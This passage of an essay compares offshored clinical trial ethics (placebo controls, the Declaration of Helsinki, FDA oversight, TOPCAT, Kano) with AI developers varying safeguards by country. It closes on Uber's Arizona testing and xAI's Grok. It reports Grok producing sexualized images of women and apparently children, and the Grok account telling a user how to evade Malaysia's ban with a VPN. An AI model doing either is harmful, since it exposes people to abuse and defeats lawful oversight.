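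Pierik (2015), in *Human Rights and the Regulation of Transnational Clinical Trials*, reports that the bioethicist Ruth Macklin objects to the inequality itself and regards different standards of care for different countries as a double standard. An infection is as bad for a Thai baby as for an American baby, so a researcher who would prevent only the American baby's infection seems to treat the Thai baby as worth less.

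London, however, finds a contradiction in Angell's argument. The short course was likely to be better than nothing but worse than the full regimen. If researchers may never knowingly give anyone an inferior treatment, then the trial that Angell preferred was also wrong, because it gave some women the short course. The results from northern Thailand support London's point, since babies in the group with the least treatment had more than twice the infection rate of those in the group with the most. Angell could plausibly reply that some protection is better than none, but she would then be giving up her original principle. Applied strictly, that principle would rule out any search for a cheaper and slightly worse treatment, which may be the only kind that a poor country can use.

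### The case for local standards

Varmus and Satcher, the heads of the two US agencies that sponsored the trials, replied within weeks in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that trials in poor countries should lead to treatments that benefit people there. ACTG 076 had not shown that its regimen worked in those conditions. For example, zidovudine can worsen anaemia, and many of the women in the new trials were malnourished and already anaemic. Varmus and Satcher thought a placebo comparison would give the most definite answers about safety and effectiveness, and they called the analogy with Tuskegee unfair.

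Some defenders argued more broadly that the trials left these women no worse off, because their usual care was no treatment at all. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission summarized this argument in *Ethical Issues in International Research*. Steel calls it the "no loss" view in *International Research Ethics*, a 2024 lecture at the US National Institutes of Health.

The no-loss view is flawed because it accepts whatever care people happen to get. In a 2000 paper, London distinguished between the *de facto* standard of care, which local patients actually receive, and the *de jure* standard, which they should receive. A region may lack a cheap antibiotic because its government neglects the people who live there. On the no-loss view, foreign researchers could then give these people a placebo, and the worse their government treated them, the more freely researchers could experiment on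 them. London argues instead that researchers may not withhold a treatment that is practically attainable in that place and that people could sustain over time, even if no local clinic offers it.

By this test, the full zidovudine regimen was out of reach in a country that spent $8 per person on health, and a placebo trial there could be acceptable. Thailand is a harder case. Lallemant and colleagues delivered a regimen close to that of ACTG 076 at 27 rural and provincial hospitals, so shortages of staff and equipment could be overcome, at least with a research budget. It is less clear whether Thailand could have paid for the regimen year after year. London's distinction does not settle whether the Bangkok trial was right, but it focuses the argument on facts about Thailand, which is better than arguing about "developing countries" in general. Boyd (2009) complains in *Clinical Research in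 Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that this label covers both Sierra Leone and Turkey.

Deciding what patients should receive is also difficult. Steel lists several candidates, including the care that a country tries to provide nationally, the highest level attainable there, and whatever the World Health Organization recommends. These can differ a good deal. The highest attainable level also depends on prices, which manufacturers can cut. Some critics therefore think researchers should work on cheaper drugs and better clinics before they look for second-best treatments. Steel replies that people can do both at once, and that second-best treatments may help sooner.

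But he thinks that to justify a trial, the research must also respond to local health needs and have a scientific reason for using the lower standard, even if the local care is appropriate. Of the positions in this dispute, I think only his both permits a search for affordable treatments and prevents researchers from exploiting neglect.

The "fair benefits" framework, which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues developed after a workshop in Malawi in March 2001, offers another defense of local terms. Many ethicists had held that if a trial shows a drug to work, the sponsor must make it reasonably available in the host country. Supporters of the framework consider this too strict when a community would prefer trained nurses to the drug, and too lenient when a community deserves much more than the drug in return for a risky trial. *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, by one of the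 framework's originators, argues that guaranteed access to a product should not be required for research to be approved. The host community should instead judge the whole offer and be free to refuse it.

Bioethics Today's *For a Few Benefits More* mocks this as a negotiation in which researchers refuse to supply a drug but offer five boreholes for clean water. It cites London's objection that such bargaining takes an unjust situation as its moral starting point. People who have very little may accept a poor offer, so their acceptance is weak evidence that it was fair. The framework also barely helps settle the placebo question, because a village could gain an excellent clinic from a trial in which some of its babies caught a preventable infection.

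### What the Declaration of Helsinki allowed

Both sides appealed to the Declaration of Helsinki. The 1989 text, which Angell quoted, entitled every patient in a study to "the best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". The World Medical Association has since changed the wording several times.

| Version | When a comparison group may receive a placebo | What participants can expect after the trial |
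|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Only if no proven treatment exists | No provision |
| 2000 | Only if no proven treatment exists; otherwise researchers should use the best current treatment | Access to the best treatment that the study identifies |
| 2002 clarification | Also despite a proven treatment, if there is a compelling scientific reason, *or* if the condition is minor and the placebo adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm | No change |
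| 2008 | Despite a proven treatment, only if there is a compelling scientific reason *and* no risk of serious or irreversible harm | A share in the benefits, such as the treatment or other appropriate care |
| 2013 | As in 2008, with the same limits on any treatment less effective than the best proven one | Sponsors, researchers and host governments should plan access for participants who still need the treatment |
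| 2024 | Essentially as in 2013 | Sponsors and researchers must arrange access in advance, unless an ethics committee approves an exception |

The 2002 clarification created a large exception. Relias Media's *The debate over placebo controls continues* dates it to October 2001, when the association first issued it, but the general assembly adopted it in 2002. The association still called for extreme care, but a compelling scientific reason was now enough to justify a placebo, even for a serious disease. A sponsor could have defended the Bangkok trial on that ground. From 2008 the sponsor would also have had to show that the placebo carried no risk of serious or irreversible harm, which would have been impossible because the harm was HIV infection.

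Pierik reads the 2002 text as an unequivocal demand for the best treatment available anywhere in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the exception. But the association never accepted a local lack of treatment as in itself a reason to use a placebo. Public Citizen says the drug industry and its allies in the US government and universities tried and failed to insert this argument into the Declaration.

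The 2000 text promised participants access to the treatment after a trial but did not specify who would pay. The 2008 text weakened that promise by letting researchers offer other benefits instead, much as the fair benefits framework does. Later versions strengthened it by assigning responsibility more clearly. All of these versions protect only the participants. After the Bangkok result, the Treatment Action Group, an American organization of AIDS activists, asked who would pay to give the short course to everyone else. Access afterwards also does little to help participants in a prevention trial, since no later supply of zidovudine could cure a baby who already had HIV.

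### The FDA abandons the Declaration

The Declaration is not a treaty, and its influence on drug companies depended largely on regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mattered most, because few companies can afford to give up American sales. Pierik recounts that from 1975 the FDA used the Declaration as its ethical standard for trials that companies had moved abroad. It refused to adopt later revisions and kept using the 1989 text. In October 2008 it replaced the Declaration with Good Clinical Practice, a set of procedures that regulators and drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan had negotiated.

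The FDA argued that American regulations should not depend on a document that an outside body can rewrite. The concern is reasonable, but the agency could have addressed it by adopting a fixed version, as it had with the 1989 text.

Good Clinical Practice still requires informed consent and review by an ethics committee, but it does not require treatment to be provided after a trial. Related guidance leaves the use of placebos to the judgment of investigators, patients and ethics committees, and lets the decision depend on the "population chosen". It also treats placebos as generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, so the FDA did not accept every placebo trial abroad. But the FDA did give up a text that made the best proven treatment the starting point wherever the trial took place.

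Pierik thinks the change served drug companies, which could now run cheaper and faster trials. Annas cites the change in *Globalized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* (2009) as an example of how little had improved since the 1990s.

### Surfaxin

In 2001 the American company Discovery Laboratories asked the FDA to approve a placebo trial of Surfaxin, a drug that helps premature babies breathe. Doctors already had effective drugs for this often fatal breathing condition, at $1,079 to $2,440 per treatment. According to Pierik, the company wanted to sell Surfaxin in the United States but planned to test it in Mexico, Bolivia, Peru and Ecuador. Doctors would insert a breathing tube into every baby, then give half Surfaxin and the other half "sham air".

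The trial is easy to defend on the no-loss view. If the babies would otherwise have received no such drug, half of them would gain a treatment that might save their lives, and the rest would lose little apart from the discomfort of the tube. Anyone who finds the trial unacceptable must therefore reject the no-loss view or add a condition to it.

Varmus and Satcher wrote that using poor populations to test drugs solely for developed countries violates "our most basic understanding of ethical behavior". The zidovudine trials addressed a question that mattered in Thailand, whereas the Surfaxin trial mainly addressed one that mattered to an American company. The placebo also had commercial advantages. It cost almost nothing, and comparing Surfaxin with it could not show whether the drug was worse than its competitors. The FDA requires a new drug to be effective but not to be better than existing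 ones.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of International Clinical Trials* places research on a scale from studies that matter only to the sponsor to studies that matter only to the host country. Few trials are at either extreme. In the commission's survey, 40 percent of American researchers said their funders' priorities did not match the top priorities of the country where they worked.

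Pierik proposes that the standard of care should depend on the market a drug is developed for. Surfaxin was for Americans, so the company would have to compare it with the treatment Americans receive. A charity that developed a heat-resistant version of an old drug for poor countries could test it against a placebo if patients there had no effective treatment, even if a better drug existed in rich countries. Under a strict worldwide standard, the charity would have to compare its drug with one that these patients could neither afford nor store.

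Pierik also considers the philosopher Thomas Pogge's objection that if ethical rules make trials abroad too expensive, companies may not run them, and the babies the rules were meant to protect will lose even a one-in-two chance of treatment. In this case, the company did not abandon its trials abroad. After public criticism, Discovery Laboratories dropped the placebo design and compared Surfaxin with existing drugs, partly in Latin America. One company's decision does not show that others would do the same, but it is a reason not to believe every threat to leave.

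### Two rules for an AI developer

Pierik's proposal is hard to apply to chatbots because their developers aim at nearly every market. The two older positions can be adapted more easily. One becomes a matching rule, under which developers must provide everywhere the best safeguard provided anywhere. The other becomes a rule of improvement, under which they must leave local users better off than they would otherwise be.

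| What the developer does | Match the best safeguard | Improve on what users have |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off a self-harm filter in one country to save money | Forbidden | Permitted if users still benefit overall |
| Offers a chatbot in Hausa with weaker safeguards than in English | Forbidden until the gap closes | Permitted if users still benefit overall |
| Tests an unfiltered model on users in a poor country before selling a filtered one in rich countries | Forbidden | Permitted if the test users benefit overall |
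| Keeps the chatbot out of a country | Permitted | Permitted |
| Removes the filter in every country | Permitted | Permitted if users in every country still benefit overall |

The third row is analogous to the Surfaxin case, and the rule of improvement needs an extra condition to exclude it, such as Steel's requirement that research respond to local needs. The last row shows that a developer can comply with the matching rule by making everyone equally unsafe, so that rule also needs a minimum level of protection. Matching should not require identical features, because some, such as helpline numbers, have to differ by country.

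Suppose that, among 1,000 people in crisis, 100 would come to serious harm without a chatbot, 60 with an unfiltered chatbot and 40 with a filtered one. The rule of improvement allows the unfiltered version because 60 is fewer than 100. The matching rule requires the filter, which prevents serious harm to another 20 people if the developer stays. If the developer leaves, all 100 come to harm. With these figures, the matching rule leads to less expected harm if the chance that the developer leaves is below one in three.

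The chance that a developer will leave a country rather than provide a safeguard depends on the safeguard. A developer that already runs a filter in the United States can usually run it elsewhere at modest cost, and is unlikely to leave a country to avoid doing so. Hiring reviewers who speak Hausa, or collecting enough Hausa text to train a good filter, is much more expensive.

London's distinction between what people get and what they should get is useful here. The full zidovudine regimen was unattainable in many countries because it required money, trained staff and clean water. A filter that already works in the local language requires none of these from its users, so a developer can hardly claim it is unattainable. The Bangkok researchers also had a reason to withhold zidovudine, since they learned something Thai mothers could use. A developer that switches off a working filter to save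 money gives its users no comparable benefit. The rule of improvement is more persuasive for safeguards that do not yet exist in a language, especially where the alternative is very poor, as in clinics with hardly any doctors.

### Whose standard would it be?

A single standard could impose the values of rich countries on everyone else. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and only 7 percent from Latin America and Africa. He argues that rich countries worry mainly about misuse of AI, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", or missing out on its benefits for farming, health and education. Licensing and reporting requirements that suit the European Union could slow the adoption of AI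 in countries such as Kenya.

Boyd similarly asks whether ethics committees in the host country or in rich countries are better able to set standards for a medical trial. Thailand's health ministry collaborated on the Bangkok trial, so critics in Washington who wanted to stop it were in effect overruling Thai officials about the health of Thai citizens. However, the officials' agreement does not prove that the women had a fair choice.

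The objection is strongest when a safeguard reflects a contested judgment, such as how frankly a chatbot should discuss sex with a 16-year-old, or whether it should urge an adult in distress to tell their family. It is much weaker against a filter that stops a chatbot from describing suicide methods to someone who wants to die. LaForge criticizes laws and international institutions, and does not ask developers to give poorer countries weaker filters.

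Local standards do not necessarily give local people control, either. If a company in California decides that an unfiltered chatbot is good enough for Kenyans, Kenyans have no more say than they would under a worldwide rule. To give them a say, the company would have to tell them which safeguards Americans receive and let them decide which to change.

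## What happened when clinical trials moved abroad

The dispute over placebos left open whether weak oversight drew drug trials to poorer countries, and whether participants and data were less well protected there than in rich countries. The record of those trials bears on both questions. The answers could differ, because a company might choose Peru for its many patients and then neglect them, or look for a weak regulator and still hire careful doctors.

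### How far trials moved, and why

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. In phase 1, they look for safe doses in small groups of mostly healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to patients with the disease. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in much larger groups. Regulators rely mainly on "pivotal" trials, generally in phase 3, which companies submit as their main evidence that the drug works.

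By 2009, the 20 largest American drug companies were running a third of their trials entirely outside the United States, according to an article by Glickman and colleagues cited in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010). The office, which audits the US health department, says companies moved trials abroad because they often cost less and recruit patients faster there, and because some countries require a local trial before a company can sell a drug. Glickman and colleagues quoted one executive's estimate that a leading Indian hospital charged $1,500 to $2,000 per case report, less than a tenth of the price at a second-tier American hospital.

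Poorer countries also have many "treatment-naive" patients, who have never taken a drug of the type being tested. Haeussler and Rake (2017), in *The changing geography of clinical research*, explain that these patients are less likely to have drug interactions and make it easier to show that a new drug works. Some are treatment-naive only because they could not get treatment. In those cases, the company is attracted by the same neglect that London thought researchers should not exploit.

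The European Medicines Agency (2013) counted the patients in pivotal trials that companies submitted to it from 2005 to 2011. Of almost 900,000 patients, 61.9 percent came from outside Europe. Many of these were in rich countries, since 34.1 percent of all patients came from North America and 27.8 percent from the rest of the world, a group that includes Australia, Japan and Israel. This group's share rose from 20.3 percent in 2005 to 37.3 percent in 2011, but unevenly, falling from 33.9 percent in 2008 to 23.4 percent in 2009. The agency left out five very large trials that would have hidden the trend, including one with 45,852 patients in China. Most patients had probably joined their trials between one and five years before the company applied, so the figures reflect earlier recruitment.

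China has since become much more important for clinical trials. GlobalData, a market research company, counted more than 7,100 trials there in 2024, against about 6,000 in the United States. Many of the trials in China test drugs that Chinese companies developed, so the growth is not mainly offshoring by Western companies. India, where trials declined sharply after 2010, has again become an important hub, according to *Phase III Trials in India*.

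American regulators do not automatically accept trial results from a single foreign country. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly hoped to sell in the United States based on a trial conducted only in China. The agency's advisers had voted 14 to 1 that the company should first run more trials relevant to American patients.

### Whether weak oversight drew them

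Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022), in *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, come closest to testing whether companies moved trials to avoid a law. They took 249,387 trials that began between January 2011 and July 2021 from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register. They fitted a trend to the monthly number of new trials before 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and tested whether later numbers departed from it. In countries without comparable privacy laws, phase 1 and phase 2 trials rose above the trend, but phase 3 trials did not. Countries with such laws had no significant change. A larger register kept by the World Health Organization showed a similar rise in early trials. Trials funded by industry increased by 18 percent in the countries without such laws and did not change in the others.

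Yom-Tov and Ofran then compared each country's increase with its civil liberties score from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom. Trials tended to increase more in less free countries (correlation −0.48, p = 0.008), and the scores accounted for about 23 percent of the variation between countries.

The researchers accept that they cannot prove that the laws caused the shift, and there are good reasons to doubt it. They used the civil liberties score as a stand-in for data protection because they knew of no agreed measure. They also counted the trials that began in each country without tracking companies' moves. The largest increases were in Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico, Hong Kong and Egypt, but a Cairo hospital's study of its own patients would count as much as a trial Pfizer had moved out of Germany.

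The idea that companies moved trials to avoid privacy law doesn't fit the laws well. California's law exempts most data from clinical trials. The largest decreases were in Japan and South Korea, which have their own privacy laws. Yom-Tov and Ofran grouped both countries with Europe because the EU considers their protection adequate, but the EU didn't recognize South Korea's until December 2021, after the data ended. A company that moved a trial's patients to Turkey but still directed the trial from Berlin would remain subject to the GDPR. The growth in industry trials still needs an explanation, but avoidance of privacy law is only one possibility.

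In January 2005, India dropped a rule meant to prevent foreign companies from using Indians as experimental subjects for unsafe drugs. Under this "phase lag" rule, a foreign company could test a drug in India only in an earlier phase than it had reached elsewhere. If Americans were taking part in a phase 3 trial, Indians could join only a phase 2 trial of the same drug. The government hoped the change would attract trials and strengthen Indian research.

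Rake and Haeussler (2019), in *Did relaxing clinical trial regulation enhance the stock of scientific knowledge*, examined 725 phase 3 trials that began between 2002 and 2012 with at least one site in India. Only three began before India relaxed its regulation. Of the rest, 622 had no earlier phase 2 trial in India, and companies sponsored 551 of these. The number of such trials rose until 2008 and later declined. Indian science gained little, since only 104 of the 549 articles about the trials had an author at an Indian institution.

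Three trials are a poor baseline. At about the same time, leading medical journals began to refuse articles about unregistered trials, so the register may omit many earlier ones. India also introduced patents on medicines in 2005, which gave foreign companies another reason to run trials there. The study has no comparison country. Still, many of the new trials would have broken the old rule, so its repeal must explain part of the increase.

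Poor supervision, unlike the lifting of a ban, may eventually have driven companies away from India. Rake and Haeussler suggest that sponsors became frustrated with the country's administration and lost confidence after cases of fraud and badly run trials. *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research*, a review of studies from India, reports that government approvals peaked in 2010 and fell sharply until 2013. It attributes the fall to events that began with reports of unethical conduct, such as failure to obtain consent, and led to intervention by the Supreme Court.

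Haeussler and Rake (2017) analyzed clinical trials that began between 2002 and 2012, dividing each trial equally among the countries where it took place. By this measure, China's annual total rose from fewer than 32 trials to about 522, South Korea's from fewer than 11 to almost 478, and Israel's from about 29 to almost 357. India's reached about 100 in 2006 and then levelled off at around 130. Countries that published more scientific articles hosted more trials of every type. Countries with higher prices also hosted more trials overall, though the number of industry-sponsored trials had no clear relationship with price. Haeussler and Rake therefore question the common belief that companies go abroad mainly to save money.

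This is useful evidence against the idea that companies simply moved trials to wherever labour was cheap, but it has limits. A country's general price level is a crude measure of what its hospitals charge for a trial. Dividing each trial equally among its countries also ignores how many patients each country enrolled. In the pivotal trials that the European Medicines Agency counted, India supplied about 16,800 patients and China about 8,100, even though China hosted many more trials when they were divided equally. Russia supplied about 28,100, more than any other country outside Europe and North America. Companies may therefore choose places with strong research for one kind of trial and places with many available patients for another.

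Haeussler and Rake did not measure how strictly each country supervises trials, so they could not test whether weak oversight attracts trials. None of the three studies shows that weak oversight was a main cause of the move, though the Indian case suggests that companies respond when a government removes a rule that restricted them.

### How often inspectors visited

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications with enough information, 97 (80 percent) included data from at least one foreign trial site. Only ten relied entirely on foreign data. The FDA inspected 1.9 percent of the domestic sites and 0.7 percent of the foreign ones.

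Sixty percent of the foreign sites were in Western Europe, so the foreign figure is not a good measure of how poor countries fare, although it is often taken as one. The same review's figures for Central and South America are more worrying. The region had 7 percent of the foreign sites but 26 percent of the foreign participants, many of them in very large vaccine trials. Peru had 13,628 participants, the fourth-highest total of any country, and the FDA inspected no sites there. It also inspected none in Denmark or Norway, although those countries presumably had stronger regulators of their own.

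The European regulator's inspections followed a different pattern.

| Regulator and location of sites | Sites | Inspections | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: United States | 5,459 | 102 | 1.9% |
| FDA: all other countries | 6,485 | 45 | 0.7% |
| European Medicines Agency: Europe | 25,420 | 122 | 0.5% |
| European Medicines Agency: North America | 29,807 | 70 | 0.2% |
| European Medicines Agency: rest of the world | 15,064 | 89 | 0.6% |

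The FDA rows cover applications approved in one year, while the European rows cover 2005 to 2011. The European Medicines Agency compares 357 inspections with 70,291 sites, but some of those inspections date back to 1997. The table excludes those before 2005. Its percentages are still approximate because an inspection and the application it concerned may fall in different years.

Inspectors acting at the European agency's request visited sites in the rest of the world slightly more often than sites in Europe. But national regulators also carry out their own inspections. An incomplete European database recorded more than 2,900 inspections of all kinds in Europe up to 2011, compared with 98 in Asia and 10 in Africa. A patient in Munich had a national regulator close by as well as the agency in London, whereas a patient in Lima depended much more on whatever oversight Peru could provide.

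The HHS Office of Inspector General also states that the FDA was 16 times more likely to inspect a domestic site than a foreign one, but the inspection rates of 1.9 and 0.7 percent differ by a factor of less than three. The number 16 is an odds ratio from a model that compared whole countries within each trial, not individual sites. In a trial with 40 sites in the United States and 4 in each of ten other countries, a 2 percent chance of inspection at every site would give the FDA a 55 percent chance of inspecting at least one American site, but only an 8 percent chance of inspecting at least one site in a particular foreign country. The odds ratio would be about 15, although every site had the same chance of an inspection. The site-level rates are a much better guide to how oversight differed.

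Inspections also gave participants limited protection. Most took place after the company had applied for approval, when inspectors could check the data but could no longer help anyone in the trial. Inspectors usually had one week for a foreign visit, including travel. If a company ran an early trial entirely abroad, the FDA might not learn about it until years later.

These FDA figures cover a single year, long ago. The agency has since expanded its work abroad, but its best-known recent measure concerns factories. In May 2025 it announced more unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food and medicines for Americans, and said it carried out about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in total, compared with 12,000 at home. Factory inspections don't check whether trial participants gave consent, so these totals can't be used to update the 0.7 percent.

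### Unreliable data: the TOPCAT trial

TOPCAT tested spironolactone, an old, cheap drug, in people with a type of heart failure where the heart still pumps with near-normal strength. The trial was sponsored by a US government institute rather than a drug company looking for easy approval. Overall, the drug did not significantly reduce the combined risk of cardiovascular death, cardiac arrest and hospitalization for heart failure.

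The researchers then compared the 1,678 patients from Russia and Georgia with the 1,767 from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Argentina. Patients in the Americas died or suffered one of the other events about four times as often, which raised the suspicion that many of the Russian and Georgian patients had the disease only mildly or not at all. The review *Insuficiência Cardíaca com Fração de Ejeção Levemente Reduzida* reports that spironolactone reduced the risk by 18 percent in the Americas but brought no improvement in Russia and Georgia. The difference between the two regional results was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

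Blood samples provided stronger evidence. The body converts spironolactone into canrenone, which should be present in anyone who takes the drug. *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT* (de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues, 2017) reports on samples taken a year into the trial. Among participants who reported taking spironolactone, canrenone was undetectable in 30 percent of the Russians, compared with 3 percent of those from the United States and Canada. The numbers were small. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the samples came from 160 Russian and 206 North American patients, including people in the placebo group.

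The test cannot show who was at fault. Patients may have stopped taking their pills without telling anyone, or clinics may have failed to supply the pills or falsified the records. The test also doesn't show that the Russian patients were harmed much, beyond missing a treatment that might have helped some of them. The people harmed most may have been heart patients elsewhere, whose doctors got unclear evidence about a useful drug.

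The American College of Cardiology's *Geographic Disparities* (2016) reports that TOPCAT began behind schedule and that Russia and Georgia then enrolled patients quickly. By the time the researchers noticed the problem, the two countries had contributed a large share of the trial's patients. The investigators concluded that one or two regions should not dominate recruitment and that researchers should check early for odd regional patterns. The problem was not common to all poorer countries, since the sites in Brazil and Argentina were in the group against which Russia and Georgia were compared.

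### Harm to participants

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite the Indian cervical screening trials as an example of ethics dumping. The trials took place in Mumbai, the Osmanabad district and Tamil Nadu, and their unscreened comparison groups included about 139,000 women. Eric Suba, an American pathologist who complained to the US authorities, counted at least 254 deaths from cervical cancer among these women.

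Screening would not have prevented all of those deaths. In Osmanabad, 64 of the 31,488 women in the comparison group died of cervical cancer, compared with 34 of the 34,126 women whom the researchers offered a single test for human papillomavirus, which causes the disease. At the second group's death rate, about 31 women in the comparison group would have died, so the test might have saved about 33. Neither of the trial's two other screening methods clearly reduced deaths, which supports the researchers' argument that they did not know what would work in rural India.

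The failure to get informed consent is easier to establish. The US Office for Human Research Protections concluded that women in the Mumbai trial had not been told enough about the alternatives to taking part. A woman who had known about smear tests might have looked for one elsewhere. The trials are still a poor example of regulatory arbitrage, because public agencies and a charity paid for them and they addressed a disease that kills many Indian women.

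Pfizer's trial in Kano, in northern Nigeria, is more often cited as a case of corporate abuse. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the company treated about 200 children, half with its new antibiotic Trovan and half with ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group died, and others suffered deafness, blindness or brain damage. These numbers do not show that Trovan was worse, and meningitis can cause all of these injuries. Families alleged that Pfizer had not told them their children were part of an experiment, and that it had given too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. Pfizer denied both claims and said that parents had consented orally.

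The evidence about ethical review is much clearer. Pfizer had a letter that appeared to show that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial before it began. The hospital had no ethics committee then, and the Nigerian doctor who led the trial locally later admitted that his office had written and backdated the letter. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano state, without admitting wrongdoing. Weak oversight made it easier to start the trial within weeks, but Kano also had hundreds of children sick at once in an epidemic, which no American city had.

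A trial of the antipsychotic Seroquel caused documented harm, but the reason for its location is disputed. AstraZeneca tested a slow-release version in people with stable schizophrenia at sites in India and eastern Europe. Some stayed on the drug, while others switched to a placebo. The estimated risk of relapse within six months was 14 percent with the drug and 68 percent with the placebo, and the company ended the trial early because the difference was so large. A relapse can mean psychosis and a stay in hospital, and doctors already had drugs that could prevent it.

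Van Kolfschooten and colleagues blame strict laws in rich countries for the choice of location. This is doubtful, at least for the United States, because the drug's maker had compared the original version with a placebo at North American hospitals in the 1990s, and the FDA still accepts placebo trials of antipsychotics. Doctors, ethics committees and patients in rich countries may have been less willing to take part. If so, companies were drawn by patients with fewer alternatives, and a stricter law in the host country would have helped only if it had addressed their lack of alternatives.

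Journalists, campaigners and other researchers publicized these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often trials abroad harm people, or whether such trials are worse on average than those in rich countries. Rich countries have had abuses too, including the Tuskegee study, which continued for 40 years in the United States. Measuring the difference would require a trial that follows the same plan in several countries, with someone checking consent, injuries and treatment at every site. TOPCAT allows this kind of comparison for one drug and one blood test, but no equally good comparison exists for harm to participants.

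### What trials can and cannot predict about AI

The history of clinical trials gives only modest support to the fear that AI developers will seek out badly regulated countries. Drug companies went where they could find patients quickly, where scientists were capable and, in India's case, where the government had lifted a restriction. This history better supports the worry that a developer will expand rapidly in a country for ordinary commercial reasons and fail to check how well its safeguards work there. Researchers in the TOPCAT trial were behind schedule and welcomed fast recruitment, and they found the problems late. An AI company could likewise welcome rapid growth in users and find problems late.

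The comparison with clinical trials may be too optimistic in one respect. American regulators have a selfish reason to care about trials in Russia, because bad data from a clinic there can mislead a cardiologist in Boston, but that reason does not apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous answers only in Hausa. Regulators have a stronger incentive to care about training data, because a diagnostic system built on unreliable foreign records could harm patients in the country that buys it.

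We cannot use inspection rates and death counts from drug trials to predict how often an AI safeguard will fail in Nigeria or Peru. But outsiders can measure such failures more easily than harm in a trial, since comparing a chatbot's replies in Lisbon and Luanda could take an afternoon. The TOPCAT researchers needed stored blood to find out who had taken a pill, and they published the result three years after the trial's main findings.

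## Where AI developers vary safeguards by country and customer

Uber is the clearest case of an AI developer moving a risky activity to a place with weaker oversight. In December 2016 the company began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. The permit cost $150, and holders had to report crashes and how often a human driver took over from the software. Uber argued that it needed no permit because an employee was always ready to take control. After a week the state cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked its fleet to Arizona, which required no special permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company and criticized California for "more bureaucracy and more regulation".

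On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee at the wheel was looking at her phone, and the board called her inattention the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department among the contributing factors, and recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a risk management plan before testing.

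This was regulatory arbitrage, but the rule Uber avoided was mild, and the company obtained a California permit only three months after leaving the state. The permit would probably not have revealed the software flaw, so Herzberg might have died under California's rules too. Uber also lowered its own standard in late 2017, when it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Arizona's rules allowed this cut but did not cause it. Uber returned to two employees when it resumed testing in Pittsburgh after the crash.

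### Grok and geoblocking

A chatbot developer can vary a safeguard between countries without relocating anything. Elon Musk's company xAI offers its chatbot, Grok, through Grok's own app and website and through Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any picture on the network with Grok. Many used it to undress women in pictures, and some did the same to pictures of children.

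The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026), the group examined a sample of 20,000 from roughly 4.6 million images, judged 65 percent of the sample to be sexualized and scaled up the result. The estimate for children is based on 101 images. Even if the sample was random, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

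On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". The lapses were partly due to neglect. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. But xAI had also introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content in summer 2025. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

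The first governments to block Grok were in Southeast Asia. Indonesia acted on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, and SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026) names the Philippines as the third. Indonesia's communications minister called sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens", according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Oversight was weak in the richer United States, where California opened an investigation but the tool kept running with little government intervention, as Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported.

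The blocks were easy to evade. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* quotes the Grok account telling a user that people could get around Malaysia's block with a virtual private network (VPN), which can disguise their location. All three countries restored access after promises of further safeguards.

On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users. Five days later it announced two rules, both quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The first barred the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and it applied to all users in every country. The second geoblocked the generation of images of real people in such clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which X did not name. News reports often conflated the two rules. Both concerned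 Grok within X, and neither mentioned the separate Grok app or website.

The geoblock is a clear example of a safeguard that a company could have applied everywhere but chose to apply only in some countries. X had already built the block, so extending it would have taken little extra effort. The law determined where X applied it, but X did not claim that any country's law prevented it from applying the block more widely. As a matter of policy, people in other countries got less protection than the company's own best practice.

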